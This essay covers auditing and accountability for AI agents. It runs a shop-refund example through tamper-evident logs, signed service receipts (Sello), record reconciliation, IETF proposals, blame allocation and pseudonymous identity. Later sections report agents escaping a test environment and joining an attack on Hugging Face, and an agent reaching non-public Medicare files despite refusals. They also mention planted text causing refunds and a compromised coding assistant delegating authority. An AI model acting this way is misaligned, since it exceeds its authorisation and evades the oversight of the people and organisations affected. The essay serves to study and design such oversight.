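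### Preserving a false name

However, a tamper-evident log preserves a false "Ben" just as well as a true "Ana", and the seal may make an auditor more confident in the false name. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that someone with the signing key can seal a false record and that no later check will detect it.

The log still shows who said what and when, although the objection is correct that it can't show whether what they said was true. The entry is evidence that at 14:02 the gateway recorded a request in which the sub-agent named Ben as the person asking for the refund. That can be true even if Ben never asked for it. The record is worth preserving because people may change their account once something has gone wrong.

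When the shop logged the refund, nobody expected the customer's bank to dispute it a week later. If a witness has covered the entry by then, a manager can't secretly change it to blame Ben. If the entry already names Ben and an airline's records show that he was on a plane, the shop can't secretly replace his name with a more plausible one either.

A tamper-evident log mainly protects against cover-ups that begin after the event. It is much weaker against fraud planned in advance, because a manager who intends to issue an improper refund can enter Ben's name from the start.

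The shop can write an entry on Friday and date it Monday, so the entry's time also needs outside evidence. A timestamping authority can sign the entry's hash together with the current time, which shows that the entry existed by then. Checkpoints can show that the entry wasn't in the log earlier. If Monday's checkpoint covers 4,000 entries and Tuesday's covers 4,200, the shop added entry 4,100 between the two.

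To fix an honest mistake, the shop should add a new entry, such as "correction to entry 2: Ana, not Ben", and leave the old one in place. The auditor can then see both names and how long the shop took to correct the error. A correction made ten minutes after the refund is much more convincing than one made the day after the bank complained.

### Erasing Ana's name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. If Ana leaves the shop and asks it to delete her data, the shop may have to remove her name from a log designed to reveal deletions. One exception covers data needed for legal claims, but it would hardly justify keeping every employee's name forever. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between keeping detailed logs and collecting as little personal data as possible, but do not resolve it.

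Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, timestamp and link to the previous record, and adds the reason for the deletion. Because the contents have changed, the next record's link no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash. This lets a program checking the log accept the mismatch.

A dishonest shop could replace the record of an embarrassing refund with a tombstone and give "GDPR request" as the reason. The auditor would see that a record had existed but couldn't check why it was gone. The shop could reduce suspicion by having an outside party, such as an auditor, confirm each erasure request and sign the tombstone.

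Somebody may also be able to work out the name from the hash that remains, even if, as Sharif claims, nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. If the shop has 50 employees, somebody who knows everything else in the record can hash it with each name in turn and see which result matches. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and delete the number along with the name.

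Another method is to encrypt each record and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The hashes stay the same, so the log still passes every check. In Agent Flight Recorder, the key for each event is derived from a key for its whole batch, so if only the event's key is deleted, it can be computed again. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend destroying or replacing the batch key. But under their formula, anyone with the system's master secret can recompute the batch key, so the shop would have to deal with that secret too. The log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted contents, so the guessing problem remains. The researchers don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

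Keeping sensitive data out of the log from the start is simpler. If the log contains only random staff numbers, the shop can erase Ana's data without changing the log by deleting her name from the separate table that matches numbers to people. Software that removes sensitive data automatically needs more care. In a test of NovaFabric, automatic removal deleted all 14 kinds of planted passwords and keys, but it also destroyed three of nine harmless values, including a run identifier that an investigator might need to link a refund to a conversation. After a repair, all nine harmless values survived.

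Whichever method the shop uses, erasing Ana's name weakens accountability, because an investigator could still show that the shop logged a $480 refund but not that Ana had asked for it. The shop therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep the name. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least 12 months. For refunds, the shop should keep the name at least until the customer's bank can no longer dispute the payment.

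## Receipts from the services an agent calls

Keeping logs for longer doesn't help if the shop never logged the refund. The payment company still has a record, because it received the request and paid out $480. It can issue a receipt, which is a signed statement of what it received and did. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the payment company's signing key.

The payment service is in a good position to keep this record. It receives the request after the model, the client software and the gateway have finished with it, so its copy includes any changes they made. It can also record whether the money moved. It usually has different interests from the shop, and a shop manager who wants to hide a refund has no control over the payment company's books. But the payment company may want to hide its own mistakes, such as sending a refund twice. A receipt also cannot correct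 a false name, because the payment service gets the name from the request.

### How Sello works

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for such receipts called Sello. It is designed for people and companies that let someone else run their agents. Suppose the shop now rents its support agent from a hosting company. The shop is then the agent's owner, and the hosting company is the operator. One refund works like this:

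1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the shop, which holds the private key, can read it. The server that issues the agent's token includes the public key in the token and signs it.
2. The sub-agent presents the token with its request. The payment service checks the token's signature, then makes or refuses the refund.
3. The payment service writes a receipt, encrypts it with the shop's public key and signs the result with its own private key.
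4. It sends the receipt to a public Merkle log with outside witnesses, which returns an inclusion proof.
5. The shop computes the hash of the token and asks the log for every receipt labelled with that hash. It checks each proof and signature, then decrypts the receipts.

The encryption key has to be in the token because the payment service may not know who owns the agent. If the agent supplied the key separately, a compromised agent could supply a different one, and the shop couldn't read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token would invalidate the issuer's signature.

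The receipt itself is short:

| Field | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A code derived from the token |
| Type of action | A tool call |
| Input | A hash of the request |
| Output | A hash of the reply |
| Result | Success (the alternatives are "error" and "denied") |
| Time | 14:02:11 |

The payment service can also issue a receipt for a refund it refuses, so an auditor could learn of an earlier failed attempt. But the receipt's standard fields don't include the amount, the order number or anyone's name. If the agent's log has $48 for a $480 refund, the shop can hash the logged request and find that it doesn't match the receipt. This exposes the error but not the right amount. The payment service could add the amount in the optional fields that Figuera allows.

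The shop can look up receipts only for tokens it has on record. If its server issues a new token for every refund, which is safer, the shop has to keep each token's hash. If a gateway uses a single credential for all refunds, every receipt has the same label, and the shop can't use it to link a receipt to Ana's conversation.

### What the hosting company can't do

Figuera assumes an attacker who can take over the agent, edit its logs and control everything the operator runs, including the network. The attacker can also read the public log and submit false entries to it. Figuera also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

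Under these assumptions, the hosting company can't forge a receipt or change one without detection. This is a clear improvement on the receipts Basu tested, which a dishonest operator could forge because they came from the software running the agent.

The design also depends on the server that issues tokens, but Figuera's assumptions don't cover that server's signing key. If the hosting company controlled the server, it could issue a token containing the company's own encryption key. The payment service would then create an accurate receipt that the shop could neither find nor read. The shop should therefore issue the tokens itself.

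A shop that runs its own agent is both owner and operator. Receipts then help the shop catch a faulty agent, but they do little for the customer's bank, because only the shop can decrypt them. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt for a regulator, who could read it without the owner's cooperation, but has not built this.

A thief with the payment company's signing key could put any date on a false receipt. Sello therefore checks whether the key was valid when the log added the receipt. If a thief steals the key on Monday and the company revokes it on Wednesday, a false receipt submitted on Thursday fails the check, even if the thief dates it to Sunday. A false receipt submitted on Tuesday passes, because the log added it before the revocation.

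### The cost of a receipt

Figuera measured the cryptographic work on a laptop. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. About 1% of receipts took more than 1.5 milliseconds to create. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. The shop could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These tests used a simulated log inside the same program, so the figures don't include network delays or the time a real log takes to add an entry. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. The payment service should still record the request before it pays, as a gateway should, so that a crash doesn't leave the refund without a receipt.

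### One valid receipt, or all of them

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log has returned every matching receipt. If the log contains 20 receipts for one of the shop's tokens and returns only 10, those 10 pass every check, and nothing in them reveals that the others exist.

Figuera describes three ways this can happen. The log's operator may withhold receipts, the shop may search the wrong log, or the log's index may not cover the label the shop searches for. The last problem affects Sello's own reference log, Sigstore Rekor, which doesn't index arbitrary labels of this kind.

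| Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The log signs a statement that its answer is complete | The statement may be false, though the shop can prove this if a missing receipt turns up |
| The shop downloads the whole log and searches it | The download may be very large |
| Services send each receipt to several logs | All the logs may withhold the same receipt |

Downloading the full log is the safest of these remedies for an important investigation. A log of 100 million receipts would be about 47 gigabytes, and the shop would need to decrypt only the receipts with its own labels. The current version of Sello doesn't guarantee a complete set of receipts, and Figuera advises anyone who needs a complete set for an audit or a regulator to plan for one of these remedies.

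### Actions without a receipt

Even a complete set of receipts covers only calls to services that issue them. If the agent sends a customer's address to a service that doesn't issue receipts, or deletes a file on its own computer, there is no receipt. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation. The shop can't tell whether an agent did nothing or acted elsewhere.

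One possible remedy is a heartbeat, a receipt that chosen services issue every few seconds whether or not the agent has called them. If the heartbeats stop, the shop knows that something is blocking its receipts. Figuera has not built this either, and acknowledges that an operator could block the heartbeats too. The heartbeats would also continue while the agent used a service outside the scheme. The shop would have to restrict the agent's network access to prevent that.

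Collusion is a different problem because the receipt exists but is false. If the payment company and the hosting company agree to invent a refund, the payment company can sign a receipt for it. Figuera proposes looking for receipts from other services. A real refund might also produce a receipt from the email service that sent the confirmation, and the customer's bank would have a record of the money arriving.

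Checking with other services is a good way to catch an invented refund but a poor way to catch a false name. If the agent puts "Ben" in both a genuine refund request and the confirmation email, the two receipts accurately record the name the agent supplied, but they add no independent evidence that Ben asked for the refund.

### Why a service would take part

Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that none had a reason to. The paper suggests that regulation could require receipts, payment systems could make them a condition of getting paid, or customers could pay more for services that issue them.

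Figuera cites the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, but those concern high-risk AI systems and the companies that deploy them. A payment company that only receives an agent's request may be neither a supplier nor a deployer, so the duties may not apply to it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, also expects long-term trust to require regulation. According to the same report, NIST has received around 650 emailed responses to its concept paper and is still looking for baseline requirements for trust in agents.

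Payment companies also have reasons not to take part. A signed receipt can become evidence against the company that signed it. Outsiders can't read Sello's receipts, but they can see which service signed each one, so a competitor could count a payment company's agent transactions.

A simpler arrangement may be enough for two companies with a contract. The payment company could sign a daily list of refunds and send it straight to the shop's auditor, so the agent cannot drop it. Part of this already exists in Signet, a project Figuera describes in which an MCP server signs its responses with its own key. However, Figuera's comparison of eight systems lists only Sello as having signatures from the receiving service.

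### 120, 119 and 117 refunds

Receipts are most useful when an auditor compares them with other records. Suppose that on one day the payment service records 120 completed refunds, the gateway records 119 and the agent's log records 117. The agent's log lacks three of the refunds the payment service recorded, and the gateway's log lacks one of those three.

| Where the refund appears | Number | What this shows | Explanations that remain |
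|---|---|---|---|
| All three records | 117 | The records agree that the refund happened | The name or reason may still be false |
| Payment service and gateway | 2 | The request went through the gateway | The agent's logging failed, somebody deleted the entries, the client software sent a request twice, or another program used the agent's credentials |
| Payment service only | 1 | Neither of the other records accounts for the refund | The request went around the gateway, somebody deleted entries from both logs, both logs failed, the dates differ, or the payment service's record is wrong |

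The auditor should first check the order numbers of the two refunds missing from the agent's log. If the log already has a refund for the same order and amount, the client software may have repeated the request after a timeout, and the customer may have received the money twice. Otherwise, the credential recorded by the gateway narrows the search to one copy of the agent or a program that had its credential.

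The refund that appears only at the payment service is more worrying. The auditor should first rule out a difference in dates, since the gateway may have logged the request just before midnight on Monday and the payment service just after. The auditor should then check the credential that came with the request. If it wasn't the gateway's, the request probably went around the gateway, perhaps because an employee made the refund by hand. If it was the gateway's, a lost or deleted entry is more likely, though somebody may have stolen the credential. A witness's earlier checkpoint can show whether the gateway's log once contained another entry, and the shop's bank statement can show whether the payment company paid the money.

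The auditor has to match individual refunds, because totals can hide differences. The gateway would also have 119 refunds if it were missing two of the payment service's refunds and had one that the payment service didn't, and that extra refund would need its own explanation. Figuera writes that if an agent reports a call and no receipt exists, either the agent's report is false or the service is colluding. The receipt may also have been lost, or the service may not issue receipts.

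The refund number, such as R-5519, is the best way to match the records, provided the gateway and the agent both save it from the payment service's reply. Hashes of the request are less convenient because the gateway changes the request when it replaces "Ben" with Ana's name, so the hash in the receipt no longer matches what the agent sent. The gateway should therefore keep both versions of the request.

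Traefik, the gateway company with outside witnesses, also says that gateway records aren't enough for a full investigation. According to its announcement in Help Net Security, investigators also need application records to show the business outcome, which here is whether the customer received the money.

Even if the three records match perfectly, they would leave out a refund made through another payment company. To find such refunds, an auditor has to start with the shop's bank accounts and list every company that moved money out of them.

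### Records from the user, the agent and the service

The three sets of refunds contain nothing from Ana herself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users, agents and services each record their own part, with shared identifiers to link the records. They define four types:

| Type of record | Content for the refund | Who could produce it |
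|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Ana's message about order 7731 | The shop's chat system |
| Delegation | The support agent lets the sub-agent refund $480 on this order | The agent system |
| Authorization transition | A supervisor approves the refund, which adds a permission | The approval system |
| Action | The payment service refunds $480 | The payment service |

Each record contains a trace identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to the record. An auditor can follow these references from the refund back to Ana's own words. Permissions can change during a task, so authorization has its own record type. By reading those records in order, the auditor can work out what the sub-agent was allowed to do at 14:02.

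The identifiers can be sent in a token or in a header. The agent can't change them in a token, because an issuer signs it, but they are self-reported in a header that the agent writes. The researchers also want the record store to be separate from the agent, because an agent's record of itself can't settle a dispute with a third party. A single company may still run several parts of the system, and they acknowledge that this makes collusion easier.

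The architecture has limits similar to Sello's. Kuehlewind and Birkholz state that it can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion across all the roles. It also doesn't ensure that the model behaves well.

Linked records also put privacy at risk, because services that compare trace identifiers could follow one person's activities across many companies. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The shop could limit this risk by replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, just as it could send staff numbers instead of names.

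### Proof of which software ran

The architecture also allows for remote attestation, which is evidence of what software a machine was running when it produced a record. In a typical design, a chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that stays inside the chip. A verifier compares these hashes with those of approved software and signs the result. The refund record could contain this result or a link to it.

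Attestation could expose altered client software. If somebody at the shop had changed the program to replace "Ana" with "Ben", its hash would no longer match that of the approved version. But a model error or planted text changes only what the software processes, so the hash stays the same and the attestation succeeds.

Attestation could be particularly useful at the shop's gateway, which the payment company otherwise has to trust. The payment company could inspect the gateway software once and then require evidence that the shop still runs it. If the attestation also covered the table that links logins to names, the payment company could detect a change from "Ana" to "Ben", but would still have to find out which name was right.

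Auditors also need to know what kind of attestation a record has. Kuehlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" for anything from an agent's own signed claim to evidence that an outside verifier has checked. They say attestation shows whether a record is authentic, while a transparency log shows that the record existed as claimed. A record can be authentic in this sense and still contain false information.

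### The proposal at the IETF

In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (May 2026) asked for comments on a charter for a proposed IETF working group called AUDIT. A BoF ("birds of a feather") is a session where participants discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject.

On 22 May, Kühlewind (2026; also spelled Kuehlewind) submitted the formal request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for a session that could lead directly to a working group. Kühlewind expected about 100 people and proposed a new common format for audit records, along with extensions to HTTP and possibly OAuth. The request's status changed to "declined" on 6 July, and its history gives no reason.

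The subject came up again at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, scheduled for 14 to 20 November. The agenda for the AUDIT session excluded presentations of draft solutions and allotted half an hour to discussing the group's scope and charter, then ten minutes to questions for the participants. Flanagan confirms that the session was part of the meeting, but an agenda can't show how the participants answered, so it would be premature to call AUDIT an approved working group.

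At another session, on agent communication protocols, participants supported forming a working group but not its initial scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. The chairs took the discussion back to the mailing list.

A common format would make it easier for the payment company to issue receipts, because the company would not have to support a different kind for each customer. IETF standards are voluntary, though, so the shop would still need a contract that requires the receipts.

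## From a reliable record to a responsible party

Suppose the shop and the payment company sign such a contract and every remedy works. The gateway's log, the payment company's receipt and Ana's chat message all show that the sub-agent refunded $480 on order 7731 from Ana's conversation. There was no duplicate charge, so the shop has lost $480. It still has to decide who is responsible for the loss.

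### Four parties to one refund

At least four parties could be responsible, and the delegation chain contains only some of them.

| Role | In the refund | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the action | The sub-agent | The credential in the gateway's log |
| Authorised it | Ana, and the supervisor who approved a refund above $400 | The chat history and the approval entry |
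| Configured the system | The shop's administrators, who gave the agent access to payments | Old versions of the configuration |
| Could have prevented the harm | The payment company, whose books contain only one charge | Often nowhere in the refund's record |

The last party is easy to miss because a log records what people and programs did. It has no entry for a preventive step that somebody failed to take, such as the payment company checking its books.

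The sub-agent carried out the refund in each of the following cases, but a different party should probably answer for it:

| What went wrong | Who should probably answer |
|---|---|
| Ana misread the order and told the agent about a duplicate charge | Ana, unless the shop gave her no way to check |
| The model wrote $4,800 and nothing limited the amount | The shop's administrators |
| A customer planted text that led to the refund | The customer, and the shop if it ignored a known risk |
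| The payment company paid one valid request twice | The payment company |

Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the operator, which chooses the models and tools, sets the rules and supplies the credentials. This is a sensible starting point, because the shop can change all of those things and Ana can't. They also want people to be able to contest actions that an agent took on their authority. To do that, Ana needs access to the record of what the agent did in her name, so a log that only the shop's auditors can read isn't enough.

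Tracing a chain back to a person can identify the wrong one. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an analysis of an attack in which a compromised coding assistant passed a developer's authority to a second agent, which the developer had never configured or agreed to use. A complete record would correctly show the developer at the start of the chain, but the developer authorised only the first agent.

Companies seem to recognise this. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Asked who their organisation usually holds responsible when an agent does something unintended, 28% named the security or IT team, 25% the developers, 18% the business or product owner and only 6% the user who started the task, while 15% were unsure. The respondents were describing their own departments'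 burden, and people in customer support might have answered differently.

### "I never asked it to do that"

In *The Hallucination Defense*, the blogger niyikiza gives a likely excuse: "The AI hallucinated. I never asked it to do that." Even if the model made a mistake and the speaker never gave the order, the speaker can still be responsible, for example if they are an administrator who gave the agent unlimited access to payments.

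The excuse is weak when a company offers it to an outsider. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the US, the law firm Barclay Damon's *When AI Gets It Wrong* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, expects businesses' AI-generated claims to be truthful. The firm concludes that automation is "not a defense". That warning concerns what companies tell the public, so it doesn't settle a dispute between Ana and her employer.

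Ana's own defence depends on what she approved. Suppose she signs approvals with a key that the agent can't use. They could be broad or narrow:

| What the agent did | Ana approved "refunds up to $500" | Ana approved "order 7731, $480, once" |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded $480 on order 7731 | Covered | Covered |
| Refunded $480 on order 7713 | Covered, though she never saw that order | Not covered |
| Refunded $480 on order 7731 twice | Covered | Only the first refund is covered |
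| Refunded $4,800 on order 7731 | Not covered | Not covered |

With the broad approval, Ana and the shop can both be right when she says she never asked for a refund on order 7713 and the shop says she authorised it. With the narrow approval, the shop can compare the refund with what she approved. If they match, she can't credibly deny ordering it. If they don't, she is right to deny it and the approval protects her from false blame, so the shop has to ask why the gateway or the payment company let the refund through.

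They don't answer every version of the defence. If the agent was the first to suggest that there had been a duplicate charge, Ana could say, "I ordered it because the AI told me we had charged the customer twice." Her signature wouldn't disprove this. The shop would need a copy of what the agent had told her, and it would have to decide whether she should have checked. She bears some of the blame if checking takes a minute in the order system, but if she has no access to that system, the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

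Ana could also say that she approves 300 requests a day and no longer reads them. The shop can test this by adding deliberately wrong requests that can't lead to a payment. If she rejects 18 out of 20, her approval is fairly good evidence that she considered a request. If she rejects only two, her approval is poor evidence, and a shop that knows this and keeps sending her 300 requests a day is responsible for the result. The text she approves should also come from ordinary software, not from the model.

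Narrow approvals also take time. At ten seconds each, 300 approvals a day take 50 minutes, which may be more than the agent saves. The shop could require them only for large or unusual refunds and accept responsibility for the rest itself. I expect most companies to divide responsibility in a similar way, since the alternative is to blame employees for refunds they never had time to read.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

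OpenAI's agents were involved in two incidents in the summer of 2026. Different things went wrong in each, so together the incidents show how much difference better metadata could have made.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI linked the activity to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation knew | By 16 July | 11 September |
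| Public knew | 16 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack fairly quickly, but identifying the source took longer. If every request had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack.

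However, the agents had broken out of a test environment, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An agent that has escaped its operator's controls may bypass the software that signs its requests. A signature added at the edge of OpenAI's network would be harder to avoid, but it would help only if the agents couldn't find another way out of the network.

Identifying each agent separately would have done even less to settle who had to answer to Hugging Face, because all the agents had the same operator. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Separate identifiers could help engineers find out how the attack spread and why the other 500 or so didn't join.

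In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It reached non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

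| Period | Length | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | Detection, by both OpenAI and the agency |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Disclosure, by OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Escalation, inside the Australian government |

OpenAI emailed its notice to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The email stated that an OpenAI model was involved, so these delays were not a failure of identification.

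A signed identity might have shortened the first period, but only if someone had been monitoring the portal's traffic. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also had records, but found the activity only when it searched billions of past runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese saying that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. Either side's software could have checked for a series of refusals followed by a success without knowing the agent's name.

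Other agents have gone unnoticed for as long. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes a model that mistook a real company for the fictional target of a security exercise and took several hundred rows of customer data. Neither the company nor the lab running the test noticed for three months.

Metadata would have changed nothing in the second period, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was. ITPro reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that it has also apologised and promised an Australian task force. A notification deadline would have helped more than a better log. If OpenAI had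 been required to notify the agency within 72 hours of documenting the incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier.

Better records could still help settle what the agent did. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed the site's directions. OpenAI's email describes more serious actions, in which the model read parts of internal program files, created a small test file and made the server carry out instructions. As of 25 September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

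This matters for responsibility because OpenAI had set the task and configured the agent, so the main open question is how far the agency could have prevented the access. If the site sent the agent to the files, the agency shares more of the blame. If the agent exploited a flaw to run its own instructions, the agency can still be criticised for the flaw, but OpenAI is much more responsible. A log of the exact requests, with a hash held by an outside witness since June, would be better evidence than either side's description.

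### Can companies tell agents from people?

OpenAI could eventually trace the activity to its own agent. Many companies may find that harder, although the best-known figure from the Cloud Security Alliance survey overstates the problem. The alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), puts the share that can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's at 68%. In the full report, that 68% includes everyone who chose an answer weaker than "very clearly", which might well include companies that can usually tell the two apart.

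Baron also reports that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions to whoever or whatever started them. Only 25% agreed strongly. That is close to the 28% in the alliance's survey with Strata who could trace actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The questions differ, but strong claims of traceability seem much rarer than mild ones.

The sample was also small and not random. A random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and an online survey can be off by more. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

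The answers about practice are more useful than those about confidence. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 43% said their agents use shared service accounts and 31% said their agents act under a person's identity, as happens when Ana shares her password.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase* (2026) found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access. The alliance's *Survey reveals 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments* suggests that many companies can't name the person who configured some of their agents, because they don't know those agents exist.

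### What the law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

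Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes, so an ordinary database that an administrator can change could satisfy its wording if it contained the right events. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might apply that requirement to logs, but it wouldn't clearly cover a manager who edits the company's own records.

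The article also does not generally require the name of the person behind an action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because refunds aren't among the listed uses. The agent that searches the payment database for employees with unusually many refunds is more likely to be, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If that agent flagged Ben, the Act might require a log of how it did so but not of the refunds that put his name in the database.

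In the US, the February 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence imposes no duties. For now, a contract is likely to give the payment company stronger rights to the shop's records than either of these documents does.

### Identifying an agent without identifying Ana

More identification also reduces privacy for people who have done nothing wrong, because services that share identifiers can track a person across companies. But as Flanagan points out, a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The payment company needs to know that somebody at the shop is allowed to refund $480, but it needs Ana's name only if there is a dispute. Pseudonyms and selective disclosure both rely on this distinction between authority and identity.

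A staff number is a simple pseudonym, but services that receive the same number can still compare records. The shop could instead compute a different code for each service:

code = H(secret key, Ana, name of the service)

The payment company might always receive the code 7f3a for Ana, while a delivery company receives c210. The payment company could notice that 7f3a requests an unusual number of refunds, but the two companies couldn't tell from the codes that they refer to the same person. After an incident, the payment company could ask the shop to reveal who 7f3a is, or a court could order the shop to do so.

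The shop could then falsely answer "Ben". To prevent this, it could hash each code and name together with a long random number, and send the hashes to a witness before the first refund. If the shop later had to reveal the name and the random number, a different name wouldn't match the hash. This holds the shop to its first answer but doesn't prove that answer was true.

Selective disclosure lets Ana's agent reveal only some of the facts in a signed credential about her. In a common version, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To show that Ana may refund up to $500, the agent sends the signed list, the limit and its random number. The payment company recomputes the limit's hash and finds it in the list. The other hashes reveal nothing useful about her name or staff number.

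The signed list can become a tracking code if the agent shows the same one everywhere. The issuer can prevent this by providing a fresh credential for each service, or by using more advanced signatures that let the agent present a different proof each time. Neither method helps if the services also receive Ana's email address, or if she is the only employee at the shop with a $5,000 limit. An airline needs the passenger's name to sell a ticket, so these methods protect people better while they compare flights than when they buy one.

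### United's ban on booking agents

A service may also refuse to deal with an agent that identifies itself. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines barred AI agents from booking flights or changing tickets without its permission. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, any agent that uses the website or app needs prior written permission, even if a traveller supervises it. United says it will cancel without notice any booking that breaks the rule. A correctly signed agent with Ana's narrow approval would still need United's permission.

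Some of United's reasons concern accountability. At check-in, passengers must confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items such as explosives. If an agent ticks the box, the airline records a confirmation that the passenger may never have seen. Requiring a person to tick it is reasonable, but this concern doesn't justify banning agents that only choose a seat. United also warned about agents that hold customers' passwords, a risk that delegation tokens would largely remove.

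United's other motives are commercial. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes chief executive Scott Kirby: "I don't want to create another middleman." Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* reports a similar view from JetBlue's president, who said airlines worry that these middlemen could eventually seek payment. Better identification would not ease that concern, and it would make the ban easier to enforce. An agent that expects to be refused has a reason to pose as its user, as with Amazon and Muse.

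The immediate effect is probably small. Travel Noire cites a report that United has detected relatively few bookings by agents, and Engadget notes that in one week agents placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides, out of Uber's 320 million trips and deliveries. Companies also disagree about agents. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon blocks Muse while Walmart has partnered with it.

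United's ban exempts accessibility tools, but it could still seriously affect the people Flanagan mentions who use an ordinary agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. They would lose access if United treated their agent as a booking assistant, and if they had to prove a disability to keep it, they would give up the privacy that a pseudonym was meant to protect. Selective disclosure could limit that loss of privacy by letting the agent prove that its user qualifies for the exemption without revealing the diagnosis, but United would first have to accept such a proof.
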